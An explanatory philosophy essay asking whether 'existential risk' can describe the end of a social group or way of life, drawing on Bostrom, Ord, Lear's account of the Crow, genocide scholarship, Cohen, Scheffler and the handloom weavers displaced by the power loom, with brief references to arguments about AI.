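# Whether "existential risk" can apply to social groups and ways of life: the comparison of AI with the steam engine

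## What "existential risk" means and how the steam engine enters the debate

"Existential risk" is a term from the study of catastrophes large enough to decide the future of the human race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual meaning in 2002, and people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) have since made it familiar. Those who doubt the warnings often reply that earlier machines also frightened people, and humanity survived. Steam power is an obvious example, but it fits their argument awkwardly.

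Steam-driven industry left humanity more numerous and much richer, but it also ended handloom weaving as a livelihood. According to City AM's *Warnings on AI from the Industrial Revolution*, weavers did well at first because a huge increase in cotton yarn raised demand for their work, but power looms in factories then drove them into severe poverty. The human race was in no danger, but the weavers lost their skill and standing along with their trade. Whether that was an existential catastrophe depends on what the term covers and whose existence is in question.

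### Three definitions

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the definition slightly, to a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic ...". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

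Each definition has four parts. The referent is the thing whose existence or future is at stake. The kind of loss may be death or the loss of what the referent could have become. Severity is how much must be lost to meet the definition, and permanence is whether any of it can be recovered.

| | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent | Earth-originating intelligent life | Earth-originating intelligent life | Humanity |
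| Kind of loss | Annihilation, or loss of potential | Premature extinction, or loss of potential for desirable development | Loss of long-term potential |
| Severity | Drastic | Drastic | Destruction |
| Permanence | Permanent | Permanent | Lock-in to a bad set of futures |

"Humanity" and "Earth-originating intelligent life" are closer in meaning than they look. Bostrom chose the broader phrase because he saw no reason to think that what people have reason to value stops at the boundary of a biological species. If our descendants changed so much that they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very good. Ord writes "humanity" but, in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, uses the word to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. The two terms still differ in the odd case where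 humans die out and another intelligent species later evolves on Earth. Earth-originating intelligent life would then still exist, but humanity and its descendants would not. For that reason, Convergence Analysis prefers the phrase humanity "or its descendants".

None of the three refers to a trade, a class or a people. Handloom weavers were part of humanity, but humanity kept its potential after their trade disappeared.

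Bostrom justifies setting the bar so high by the number of future lives that could be lost. He uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion. Bostrom calculates that a billion people at a time, each living about a century, would add up to roughly 10<sup>16</sup> lives over a billion years. Almost any other loss is small compared with that number, so he proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

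The sum assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom states both assumptions openly, and he offers maxipok as a guide for impersonal altruism without claiming that it is absolutely valid. Still, calling a risk "existential" now implies that reducing it should take priority over nearly every other cause, and a group that uses the word for its own loss seems to claim a share of that priority. That is much of the reason the definition is worth arguing over.

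### Where the loss of a group falls

Bostrom's papers do account for the destruction of a group. The 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a death is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Only global, terminal risks count as existential, so genocide, which the paper classes as local and terminal, does not. Bostrom adds that genocide happened to several Indian nations.

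Bostrom's definition of "terminal" matters for the weavers. A terminal outcome either annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly and radically reduces "their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to". Bostrom judges this from the position of whichever population the risk affects, so the same event can be endurable for one population and terminal for another. He writes that a Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years would be endurable for humanity but could be terminal for the ethnic groups it persecuted. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would leave humankind's potential intact but might be terminal for the cities most likely to be targets.

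So the 2002 paper already contains something very like the idea that a catastrophe can be existential for a group, though it doesn't call such a catastrophe "existential". We can call this *group-relative existential risk*, the risk that a named group, or its way of life, will end or permanently lose its potential, whatever happens to humanity.

It is less clear whether the weavers meet even the local standard. A weaver who had expected to live by his loom and ended in permanent poverty had arguably lost the sort of life he aspired to. But Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes are much harsher: death, permanent severe brain injury, a lifetime in prison, the annihilation of a people, and permanent enslavement. Losing a trade counts as terminal only if the definition depends mainly on what a person aspired to.

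Later versions of the grid raised the requirement on scope. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, describes a grid from a book that Bostrom co-edited in 2008, where an existential risk has to be "transgenerational", which means that it affects everyone now alive and all the generations that could follow. The 2013 grid has five main levels of scope:

- personal, for a risk to one person;
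- local, for a risk to a region or "a distinct group";
- global, for a risk to all or a large part of the human population;
- trans-generational, for a risk that affects humanity for numerous generations;
- pan-generational, for a risk that affects all or almost all future generations.

Severity now runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. The X stands where pan-generational scope meets crushing severity.

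Genocide is still classed as a crushing risk of local scope. The destruction of cultural heritage, which was not in the 2002 grid, is now classed as pan-generational but endurable. Genocide is as severe as a risk can be for its victims, but its scope is too narrow for it to count as existential. The loss of cultural heritage affects every later generation but isn't severe enough, because people can still live good lives without it.

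The end of a way of life harms a distinct group, which makes it "local" in Bostrom's sense even if the group lives on several continents. What disappears is also lost to everyone who comes later. To place the event on the 2013 grid, one has to split it into a harm to the weavers, which may be crushing but is local, and a harm to posterity, which lasts forever but is easy to bear. Neither harm counts as an existential risk on the grid, and Bostrom gives no rule for combining them.

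The 2013 wording also changed the description of severity, which makes it harder to include the loss of a trade. "Crushing" now means death or "a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life", and the earlier phrase about the life that people aspire to is gone. By this definition, a weaver's daughter who becomes a well-paid machinist has suffered nothing crushing, even if every aspiration her parents had for her has become impossible. Much of the disagreement about ways of life is about whether something serious has happened to that family.

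### Catastrophes in which nobody dies

Under the standard definition, many existential catastrophes leave people alive, so survival alone does not disqualify groups who lose a way of life. Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes using the concept of technological maturity, by which he means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly reach.

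*Human extinction* means extinction before humanity reaches technological maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or level off somewhat above its present level. In *flawed realisation*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". One of Bostrom's examples is a world where machines without conscious experience have replaced biological intelligence, so there is great wealth but arguably nobody to benefit from it. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity makes a good start at maturity, but later developments permanently spoil it.

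Generations could live on the plateau in comfort, without violence, and never suspect that a catastrophe had occurred. Under the definition, one would still have occurred, because humanity would have lost most of what it could have been. Ord also includes outcomes with survivors. Besides extinction, he lists a world without civilisation and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world.

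All such cases must be irreversible and affect humanity's future as a whole. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* applies the same test to the collapse of civilisation, which qualifies only if it is global and beyond recovery. The weavers therefore fall outside the definition because their loss affected one group rather than all of humanity. The loss of a way of life can count even if nobody dies, provided it is permanent and affects the whole species.

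The definition also raises the question of who decides that a future is "flawed". Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, but flawed realisation and ruination require a value judgement, and Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. He mentions that a risk could be measured by one agent's preferences, which would suit an adviser working for that agent, but he chooses an ethical standard for setting society's priorities. An adviser to the weavers would have measured the risk by the weavers' preferences.

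The 2002 paper shows that whether an event counts as an existential risk can depend on whose interests set the standard. In it, Bostrom treats a "posthuman" world, a society of people greatly enhanced by technology, as the hoped-for future that existential disasters would prevent. He then asks what follows if "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, most of whom want to go on living and see that world for themselves. In that case even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be "a major existential risk", since without a breakthrough in life extension nearly all of them would die first. Bostrom calls the "if" loaded and does not try to settle it.

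### The complaint about the name

Some readers object to the word "existential" because many existential catastrophes leave people in existence. Greaves reports their objection in a footnote, that the broad notion covers many cases "that are not obviously about the existence of anything", and has some sympathy with it. She replies that a bad name is a reason to find a better one, and that the concept would need a definition under any name. She also replies that something does cease to exist in these cases, perhaps "a flourishing future of humanity". She keeps the usual term for continuity.

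The second answer is a larger concession than it needs to be. If ending a flourishing future is enough to make a loss existential, the meaning of the word no longer gives a reason to withhold it when a fishing village or a guild loses its flourishing future. One can still withhold it on grounds of scale, and Bostrom's arithmetic supports doing so, but that is an argument about importance, which the word's definition can't settle.

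*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that writers in the field never discuss what "existential" means and treat it as a synonym for the whole of human existence in crisis. In existentialist philosophy the word concerns lived existence, or what it is to be a particular, mortal person who has to make sense of a situation. Someone who says that the power loom was an existential threat to the weavers probably means something like this. The criticism is fair as a point about vocabulary, but it does little to weaken the definitions, because Bostrom and Ord say what they mean by "existential risk" and use the term accordingly.

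Another chapter of the book, *Endgame Philosophy*, makes the bolder claim that genocide satisfies Bostrom's definition. It argues that those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently by "removing some ways of being human from the earth", which would permanently constrain humanity's potential. The argument is still about humanity as a whole, but it counts the variety of human lives as part of what humanity can lose. However, the definition requires that potential be "drastically" reduced, so one would have to show that destroying a single people removes a large part of the potential of all humanity. The argument also depends on what the perpetrators intend, and factory owners who installed power looms intended to make cheaper cloth, not to eliminate a way of being human.

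### The steam engine in the argument

By Bostrom's dating, steam power was not an existential risk. He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a large comet or asteroid impact. The first human-made one was the test of the atomic bomb, which some feared might ignite the atmosphere. He describes the wars and plagues before and since as, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". One early mention of steam in writing about the end of the world presents it as a possible defence. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes Lord Byron, who wondered whether men might one day use steam to tear up rocks and hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

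The steam engine can also be connected to existential risk in the standard sense, because it helped to begin the large-scale burning of fossil fuels. Bostrom lists runaway global warming among the ways humanity could die out, and Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. This raises the question of whether the steam engine would itself count as the catastrophe if the worst happened.

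Greaves discusses a puzzle of this form: someone helps a stranger across the road, and through a chain of accidents a permanent world tyranny follows a century later. The kind act was an existential catastrophe if the term covers any event that brings about the loss of most of the future's value, but not if what counts is the loss of *expected* value, given the evidence at the time. Greaves leans towards a definition of the second type. An engineer of 1800 had little reason to expect a ruined climate, so the steam engine would not count under that definition either. A ruined climate would also be a catastrophe for everyone, so it doesn't help answer the question about the weavers.

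The engine enters arguments about AI in four other ways, and not all of them have an author who names it.

1. Past alarms about technology were wrong, so the alarm about AI probably is too. Amar Bhidé, in Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, puts steam engines first in a list of transformative technologies that developed gradually, while CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from a Washington think tank, reasons from failed predictions such as the population bomb and peak oil.

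2. The engine was existential for some groups, so history gives less comfort than people suppose. *If AI is normal technology history is not reassuring* names steam in making a case of this kind, the blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, defends the old alarmists, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose views Knowable Magazine reports, draw warnings for AI from the early Industrial Revolution; the claim that steam was "existential" for a class is a reconstruction, which puts this kind of history into Bostrom's vocabulary.

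3. Fear of AI is at bottom the fear of losing our own way of life, much as a landowner of 1800 might have feared industrial society had he been able to see it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much fear of AI is fear of a changed future, but the version with the landowner and the steam engine is a reconstruction.

4. Humanity as a whole could become the displaced group, with AI in the position of the power loom. George Eliot was already joking in 1879, in a passage that *AI Doomerism in 1879* reproduces, about a future "parliament of machines" whose members descend from batteries and Sheffield cutting tools; the comparison with the weavers is again a reconstruction, and it is the only one of the four in which the loss could meet Bostrom's definition without any change to the referent.

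## When a way of life or a social class comes to an end

Calling the weavers' loss existential might mean only that it felt like the end of the world to them. A more exact version keeps Bostrom's two kinds of bad outcome, extinction and the permanent loss of potential, and lets the referent vary:

*A risk is existential for S if it threatens to end S or to permanently destroy S's potential.*

The formula is close to the standard definition of existential risk when S is humanity, and it describes a group-relative existential risk when S is the handloom weavers of Lancashire. But S can also be a chess club or a brand of soap, and a takeover bid can be existential for a company in this sense. A loss can therefore fit the formula and hardly matter. Anyone who thinks the weavers' loss mattered *because* it was existential still has to explain why the weavers were worth keeping as a group.

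### What has to survive

Applying the formula requires knowing what it takes for S to go on existing. Philosophers call an account of this a *persistence condition*, and it states which changes a thing can go through and still be the same thing. For example, a person is still the same person after a haircut. Groups are harder because they replace their members all the time. Every weaver alive in 1750 was dead by 1850, but people who talk about the end of the weavers don't mean those deaths.

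Whether the handloom weavers survived as a group depends on what one thought was important about them to begin with, and no further fact about looms would settle that. If it is their families, the weavers mostly survived. If it is earning a living at a handloom, they did not. If it is making cloth for wages, the group grew, because the mills hired people in large numbers.

"Potential" has the same difficulty, because S's potential has to mean what S could become while still being S, which depends on the persistence condition. The weaver's daughter who became a machinist may have had excellent prospects, but they were not prospects for weaving.

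The standard definition also relies on a generous condition for humanity's persistence, since it allows our descendants to be a different species. An equally generous condition for a people, requiring only that it have descendants, would mean that forced assimilation has never ended a people. If a people had to keep the same language, work and rites to persist, most would have ended several times. It's easy to get the answer one wants by applying a loose condition to humanity and a strict one to a tribe, or the reverse.

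Whether a way of life has ended can depend on whether we ask about its traditions or its people. In *Genocide and Social Death*, the philosopher Claudia Card (2003) discusses the philosopher Laurence Thomas's claim that the Holocaust did not cut Jews off from Judaism, because its defining traditions endured. Whole communities had perished and Yiddish was dying out, but Thomas thought the question concerned Jews as such, not a specific community such as the Jews of the shtetl, the eastern European village. Card replied that a tradition can survive while particular survivors have no way to take part in it. Many had lost their families, their villages and the way of life that went with them. Both can be right about the facts, because Thomas was asking whether a tradition persisted and Card was asking whether living people were still connected to it.

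### Five ways for a group to end

A group can end without anyone killing its members. The table separates five routes by what happens to the people involved.

| Route | Do members die? | Do they consent? | Could descendants be better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Yes | No | The dead have no further descendants; survivors' children may prosper, which does nothing for the dead |
| Forced dispersal | Not necessarily, though removals often kill | No | Possibly, as individuals living elsewhere |
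| Forced assimilation | Not necessarily | No | Possibly in income or safety, but cut off from their heritage |
| Economic obsolescence | Not from the change itself, though poverty can kill | Usually nobody asks them | Often |
| Leaving by choice | No | Those who leave do; those who stay may not | Often, and this may be why people leave |

S ends equally in all five rows. A massacre and a slow drift of young people to the city can both be existential for a village, and the formula doesn't distinguish them. That is a serious drawback if people use "existential" as a term of alarm. The massacre is so much worse because of the killing, and one can say so without mentioning whether the village persists.

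Consent is more complicated than the table shows, because people decide only for themselves, but their decisions together can end a group. When a few families leave a fishing village, the school may close, which gives more families a reason to go. Each family leaves voluntarily, yet nobody may have wanted the village to end, and the old people who remain have lost it without choosing anything. Obsolescence works similarly, except that outsiders make most of the choices. For example, few of the customers who choose cheaper cloth have any view about weavers.

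The last column also needs careful interpretation. The grandchildren's greater wealth doesn't compensate a weaver who died poor, and they may not be better off by standards he would have recognised. Still, their wealth distinguishes obsolescence from killing, and that should affect how bad we judge the ending to have been.

### "After this nothing happened"

The Crow, a people of the western United States, don't fit neatly in any row. Near the end of the nineteenth century, under pressure, they gave up hunting and moved onto a reservation. Many of them survived, so this was not extermination. The buffalo, the economic basis of their old life, were gone, and their chief, Plenty Coups, led them into farming as a deliberate strategy. In the late 1920s, near the end of his life, he said that his people lost heart when the buffalo disappeared and never got it back, and that "after this nothing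 happened."

The philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear built his book *Radical Hope* (2006) around that last remark. He looks for a way it could be literally true, setting aside the obvious psychological reading that Plenty Coups was depressed or was speaking for people who were.

His answer depends on what the Crow meant by counting coups, which the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) explains in *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of the book. A Crow warrior facing an enemy would plant a stick in the ground to mark a line that the enemy must not cross, and then had to hold the line or die there. The Crow were nomads whose territory moved with the hunt, and planting the stick forced rivals to recognise a boundary. It was central to Crow ideas of honour. Before the reservation, a warrior who planted his stick and was driven back had failed at something everyone understood. Afterwards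 there was no intertribal war, so nothing anybody did with a stick could amount to counting coups, or even to a failed attempt at it.

Lear uses the example of ordering a buffalo burger in a restaurant. If the last buffalo is dead, the customer can still order the burger, but the waiter will say there are none. If restaurants no longer exist, there is no such act as ordering. Lear thinks the second case is closer to the Crow's predicament.

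The Crow's loss was different from hardship, however severe. A hunter who comes home with nothing goes hungry, but he is still a hunter and can hope for a better day. His misfortune makes sense within his way of life. The Crow lost the concepts by which a day could count as good or bad. Taylor quotes a Crow woman who said afterwards, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand." Lear describes this as the loss of a point of view, and insists that it is a real loss, not one that only appears from a certain perspective.

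How far this applies to a trade depends on how much of life the lost activity organised. War shaped nearly everything in Crow life. Taylor cites the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who found that children took their names from a famous man's exploits, that women drew honour from their husbands' deeds, and that people prayed mainly about war. An ex-warrior could not simply turn to fatherhood instead, because much of a father's role was to pass on a warrior's skills. Taylor contrasts this with a modern violinist or footballer whose whole profession disappears overnight. The loss would be terrible, but such a person could still be a parent, a churchgoer or a political activist, and do well at those things by standards that had never depended on the old profession.

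Taylor sees "less drastic versions" of culture death in the mining villages of Wales and West Virginia, and among workforces whose products have become obsolete. The handloom weavers probably belong with these. A weaver who lost his trade could still be a husband and a Methodist, and people still knew what made a good or bad one. But where a whole district depended on weaving, the trade also determined who deserved respect and what a father could teach his son. Lear's idea applies to the weavers to the extent that their trade played this role.

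Even for the Crow, the loss may not have been complete. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, thinks that Lear wavers between saying that the Crow way of life became impossible and saying that it became unintelligible. The difference affects how permanent the loss is. An impossible way of life might return if conditions changed, or at least people can remember it and mourn it accurately, whereas an unintelligible one would make no sense even to those who had lived it. Plenty Coups could explain his old life to a biographer, which suggests that he still understood it well but could no longer live it.

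In an interview, the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he doesn't know what Plenty Coups meant. He was asking what the chief might have meant if he was trying to say something true. So the book shows that a group can suffer this kind of loss and gives good reasons to think the Crow did, but it doesn't show what Crow people in general experienced.

Lear also thinks something can survive. Plenty Coups had gone into the wilderness to seek a dream, as young Crow men might, and the dream he reported foretold that the old life would end but that the Crow would survive if they learned to listen like the chickadee, a bird they associated with close observation. He could not say what survival would look like. Lear calls this *radical hope*, meaning hope for a good that one does not yet have the concepts to understand. It also called for a new kind of courage that did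 not depend on battle. Plenty Coups urged young Crow to go to university, and he led delegations to Washington that lobbied successfully to keep control of large territories.

A later episode makes it harder to say what had ended. Lear helped arrange an exhibition of Crow art and history at the Field Museum in Chicago with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, who fought for a year over how to present it. At a ceremony for the exhibition, a tribal leader told her that she had counted coups. Lear believes that she had, although no warrior of Plenty Coups's youth could have understood how. The Crow ended in the nineteenth century if their persistence condition is the life of buffalo hunting and war, but they are still here if it is a community that can decide for itself what now counts as a coup. They don't take this for granted. When Lear first spoke on the reservation, the elders wanted to know how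 the Jews had survived for so long.

### When someone sets out to end a group

Nobody planned the end of handloom weaving in the way that states have planned the destruction of peoples. The law on such plans began with Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer who coined the word "genocide" while a refugee in the United States. In *Genocide*, Lemkin (1944) defined it as a coordinated plan to destroy the "essential foundations of the life of national groups" in order to wipe those groups out. These foundations included political and social institutions, language, religion, culture and economic existence, as well as the safety and lives of individuals, so his definition was not restricted to mass killing.

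Lemkin's evidence came from the decrees of the German occupation. In Luxembourg the occupiers made people with non-German first names take German ones. In the Polish areas they kept young Poles out of the liberal arts and steered them towards trade schools, to supply German industry with skilled labour. Lemkin didn't treat culture as separate from bodily survival. In the same chapter he recorded the food rations, under which Germans received 93 per cent of their pre-war diet and Jews 20 per cent.

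The economic measures Lemkin described are the closest parallel to what happened to the weavers. In the Polish lands that Germany annexed, the authorities gave licences for trade and handicrafts to Germans and only in exceptional cases to Poles, which drove Poles out of those occupations. Lemkin held that destroying a group's economic foundations cripples its development, partly because people who struggle daily for bread have little time or energy for anything else. That would also be true of weavers ruined by competition. But Lemkin's definition of genocide requires a coordinated plan to annihilate the group, and the mill-owners had no such plan. His work supports the idea that a livelihood can be part of what keeps a group in existence, but it doesn't support calling mechanisation a kind of genocide.

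The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948 is narrower than Lemkin's concept. It covers five acts when committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group: killing members, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing conditions of life calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly transferring children to another group. It does not include cultural genocide as a separate category, and it does not mention suppressing a language, burning a library or closing a people's institutions, all of which Lemkin had described. The historian Dirk Moses describes the Convention as a reduction of Lemkin's broad concept. The list of protected groups also leaves out social classes, as well as political groups, which an earlier draft had included.

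Card argues that the harm specific to genocide is *social death*, the loss of social vitality. By social vitality she means the relationships, within and between generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. Survivors may lose their cultural heritage, and their descendants may be what the sociologist Orlando Patterson called "natally alienated", cut off from birth from the traditions and projects of earlier generations. On this view, the phrase "cultural genocide" is misleading because it implies that some genocides do not harm culture. Card also counts some acts that kill nobody as genocidal. If a state takes children away and raises them in another group, the children may adapt well, but their parents still lose social vitality.

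The victims, for Card, are individual people, and talk of a "targeted group" is convenient shorthand. This removes one puzzle about the formula. If S's end matters because of what it does to the members, there is no need to suppose that S is an extra victim with interests of its own. But it also limits what the formula can establish, since a group might end without doing its members much harm. The last speakers of a dialect may all be happily bilingual. (The dialect could still be worth saving for other reasons.)

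Card's account covers some groups that the Convention leaves out. Stalin's grain policies in the 1930s starved millions of peasants, and scholars disagree about whether this was genocide, partly because he wanted the grain to trade for industrial materials. Card argues that intolerable harm can make a deed evil even when the perpetrator had another goal. She concludes that mass murder "and other measures" are genocidal if they aim at, or foreseeably result in, the annihilation of a group that contributes significantly to its members' social identity. She excludes temporary or specialised groups, which lack the necessary continuity and comprehensiveness. A peasantry could easily qualify. Handloom weavers might qualify in districts where weaving had shaped family life for generations, but weaving could also be just a job, as bus driving is now, for people whose identity came mostly from elsewhere.

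### Whether a class is worth preserving

Karl Marx would have found the idea of preserving a class odd. He thought classes exist because of relations of production, meaning who owns the means of production and who has to work for whom. Capitalists are a class because they own factories and hire labour, and wage workers are a class because they own little except their ability to work. If these relations change, the classes disappear, even if all their members are alive and well. In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels expected the workers to take power and abolish the conditions that make classes possible, including their own position as a class. They saw the end of the working class as the workers' emancipation rather than a loss to them.

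On this view, a class clearly exists for as long as the relation that defines it, but that gives no reason to want the class to last. The relation might be exploitative, in which case the aim is to end it. Abolishing the relation, however, is very different from destroying the people in it. "Abolish the peasantry" could mean land reform and schooling, or it could mean starvation. Most of what is terrible in Stalin's case would still be terrible if the peasants had not been a class.

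Slave-owners are the clearest example of a class whose end was a gain. Once the law stops recognising property in human beings, the class no longer exists, although its former members may still have their houses, families and a good deal of money. Abolition was therefore an existential risk for the slave-owning class (S) under the formula, because it ended S and permanently destroyed S's potential. Anyone who treats "existential for S" as a reason to protect S has to explain why it was not a reason to protect slave-owners.

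Lear's kind of loss can occur here too. After abolition, a planter who had learned that a gentleman's honour lay in mastery over others could do nothing that counted as mastery in the old sense. His bewilderment may have been real, but it did not justify restoring slavery. Card's account explains more of the moral difference, because slavery is one of her main examples of social death. *Genocide is social death* (Card 2012) quotes Patterson's observation that slaveholding societies defined the slave as a socially dead person, someone with no social existence apart from the master. The slave-owners' standing depended on denying other people a social existence of their own, and for Card the loss of that existence is what makes the destruction of a group so bad.

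The old Crow life also had victims, since honour required war against neighbouring tribes, but the Crow could stop fighting and still be Crow. A slave-owning class can't give up owning slaves and remain one, because the harm is what makes it that class. This seems the most useful difference between a people and a class in Marx's sense. A class in this strict sense is defined only by its economic position, while a people usually shares many things, such as language, kinship, stories and places, and can drop a cruel practice and keep the rest.

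Real classes are rarely defined only by a position in production. Over several generations, people who share such a position also come to share skills, songs, manners and ideas of what they owe to one another. These can be worth keeping even if the position isn't, and some can outlast it. The handloom weavers' position wronged nobody. Mechanisation brought cheaper cloth and the wealth that followed, and the end of the weavers was a loss that came with those gains. The end of slavery was different because the end of the class was part of the gain.

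### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) agrees with conservatives on one point. He defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. If value were all that mattered, people would have no reason to hesitate before demolishing a good old town to build a slightly better one. Many people do hesitate, and Cohen thinks they have a reason to. He considers three ways of accounting for it.

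The idea he develops most is that a person can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value it contains. The second is that a person can value something because of a special relation to it, as people do with a childhood home. The third is that people should accept some things as given and not treat the whole world as material to be shaped.

This is a much better argument for a weaving village threatened by a richer factory town than the claim that the village faces an existential risk. It explains how something can be lost even if the town is better in every measurable way. But it doesn't show that anyone should have stopped the power loom. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains the paper, describes the bias as non-absolute, so other considerations can outweigh it. Cohen didn't specify how much weight to give each. The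 blogger Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. Keeping the handlooms in business would have meant more expensive clothes for many poor people, and his argument doesn't settle how much extra expense would have been acceptable.

Philosophers also disagree about where the reason to conserve comes from. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes "existential", "attitudinal" and "object-affecting" versions of the view. His "existential" does not refer to human extinction. He finds problems with the first two versions that he thinks the third can solve. A sceptic might say that the bias is only personal attachment. People love their own village and would not swap it, but that needn't give a stranger a reason to pay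 for its upkeep.

Cohen's three strands give different results when the thing to be conserved is a slave-owning class. His main argument concerns existing things *that have value*. A relation in which some people own others has no value of the relevant kind, so the bias does not protect the class as such. It can still apply to what the owners had around them, such as a fine building or a way of playing the fiddle, and those can survive abolition. Personal value is a less comfortable case, because a planter might sincerely have cherished his position as part of his family's history. Cohen's account seems to give this attachment some weight, although the claims of the enslaved would overwhelm it. Accepting the given is the most dangerous strand to use on its own, because slavery had been a given for a very long time and many people accepted it for that reason.

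### Scheffler on needing successors

In *The Afterlife* (2012), Samuel Scheffler explains why the end of a group can damage its members' lives before it comes. He asks you to imagine knowing that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You would lose nothing in your own lifetime. Yet Scheffler thinks most people would be profoundly dismayed, and that many of the things they do would come to seem less worth doing.

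Scheffler's clearest example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and its benefits would mostly go to people over a long period after that. Researchers happily work on it although they expect to die before it succeeds. If everyone else were about to die too, they would have much less reason to continue. The same is true of much political reform, building and scientific work, and Scheffler suspects that people would also be less willing to have children. He is less sure about art and scholarship. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of other people after our deaths matters more to us than our own survival, because so many of the things we care about depend on others living on.

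The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the effect would spread so far. He thought that people could go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake, and that a marvellous work of art might be worth making even if nobody would be around for long to see it. This is a fair limit on the claim, but it doesn't apply to the cases of research and reform.

The end of a trade removes only some of the people who could continue a person's work, while an asteroid that killed everyone would remove them all. A cancer researcher from a disappearing people can expect outsiders to carry on the research. The projects at risk are those that only members of the group can continue. A master weaver training an apprentice or a poet writing in a dying language needs particular kinds of successor, so humanity's survival is little consolation to them.

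Scheffler's argument comes closest to the formula when he discusses groups directly. He sees "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last, and he includes practices and ways of life among the things people value. No individual can preserve these for long, so people join traditions, which he describes as practices meant to preserve what people value beyond a single life or generation. Some people care about the survival of their clan or nation almost as much as that of their loved ones. The group's survival lets them imagine a future in which, if they were somehow still alive, they would be socially at home. Members lose this if the group ends, even if they die comfortably before it happens.

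All of this could be true of a slave-owner. He might have spent forty years building up a plantation for his sons and teaching them to run it, and abolition would have made those years look pointless. Scheffler's argument explains his dismay as well as anyone's, but it gives no reason to continue the plantation. On Scheffler's account, valuing something includes *believing* that it is valuable, and the slave-owner's belief was false. Scheffler also says that he is describing people's attitudes, not trying to show that they are rational. A weaver who hoped to pass on his loom and his skill may have felt much the same when his son went to the mill. But the weaver was right to think he had something worth passing on, and his son could have it without anyone being enslaved.

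## What steam power ended and for whom

"Steam" is shorthand for a series of inventions, several of which did not use steam at first. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny, from the 1760s, ran by hand and fitted in a cottage. Richard Arkwright patented his water frame in 1769 and put it in factories beside rivers. Steam engines replaced the water wheels later, and power looms became common only in the 1820s. Because spinning was mechanised before weaving, hand spinners lost work first, beginning in the 1780s, when water drove most of the new mills. Hand weavers began losing theirs a generation later.

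### The engine and the machines it drove

The steam engine only turned the shaft that drove the power loom, and it was the loom that competed with the hand-loom weaver. Very little of the loom's running cost was steam. Robert Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) models a mill with 100 power looms and a ten-horsepower engine. The engine cost £750, about a sixth of the fixed investment. Coal added a little over 3 pence to the cost of a 29-yard piece of cloth that sold for about 300 pence. Edmund Cartwright, who invented the power loom, used a bull to drive a mill of twenty looms before he used a steam engine.

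The first profitable power loom, built by William Horrocks in 1802, was slower than a good hand weaver. The weaver averaged 65 passes of the shuttle a minute, allowing for stops, and the loom managed 35. The loom could still compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A new machine for stiffening the yarn also allowed one weaver with an assistant to mind two looms. Cottage weavers therefore lost work partly because factories ran long hours and paid low wages. Steam did let owners build in towns, away from fast rivers, but *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds that its effect appeared in productivity figures only after 1830.

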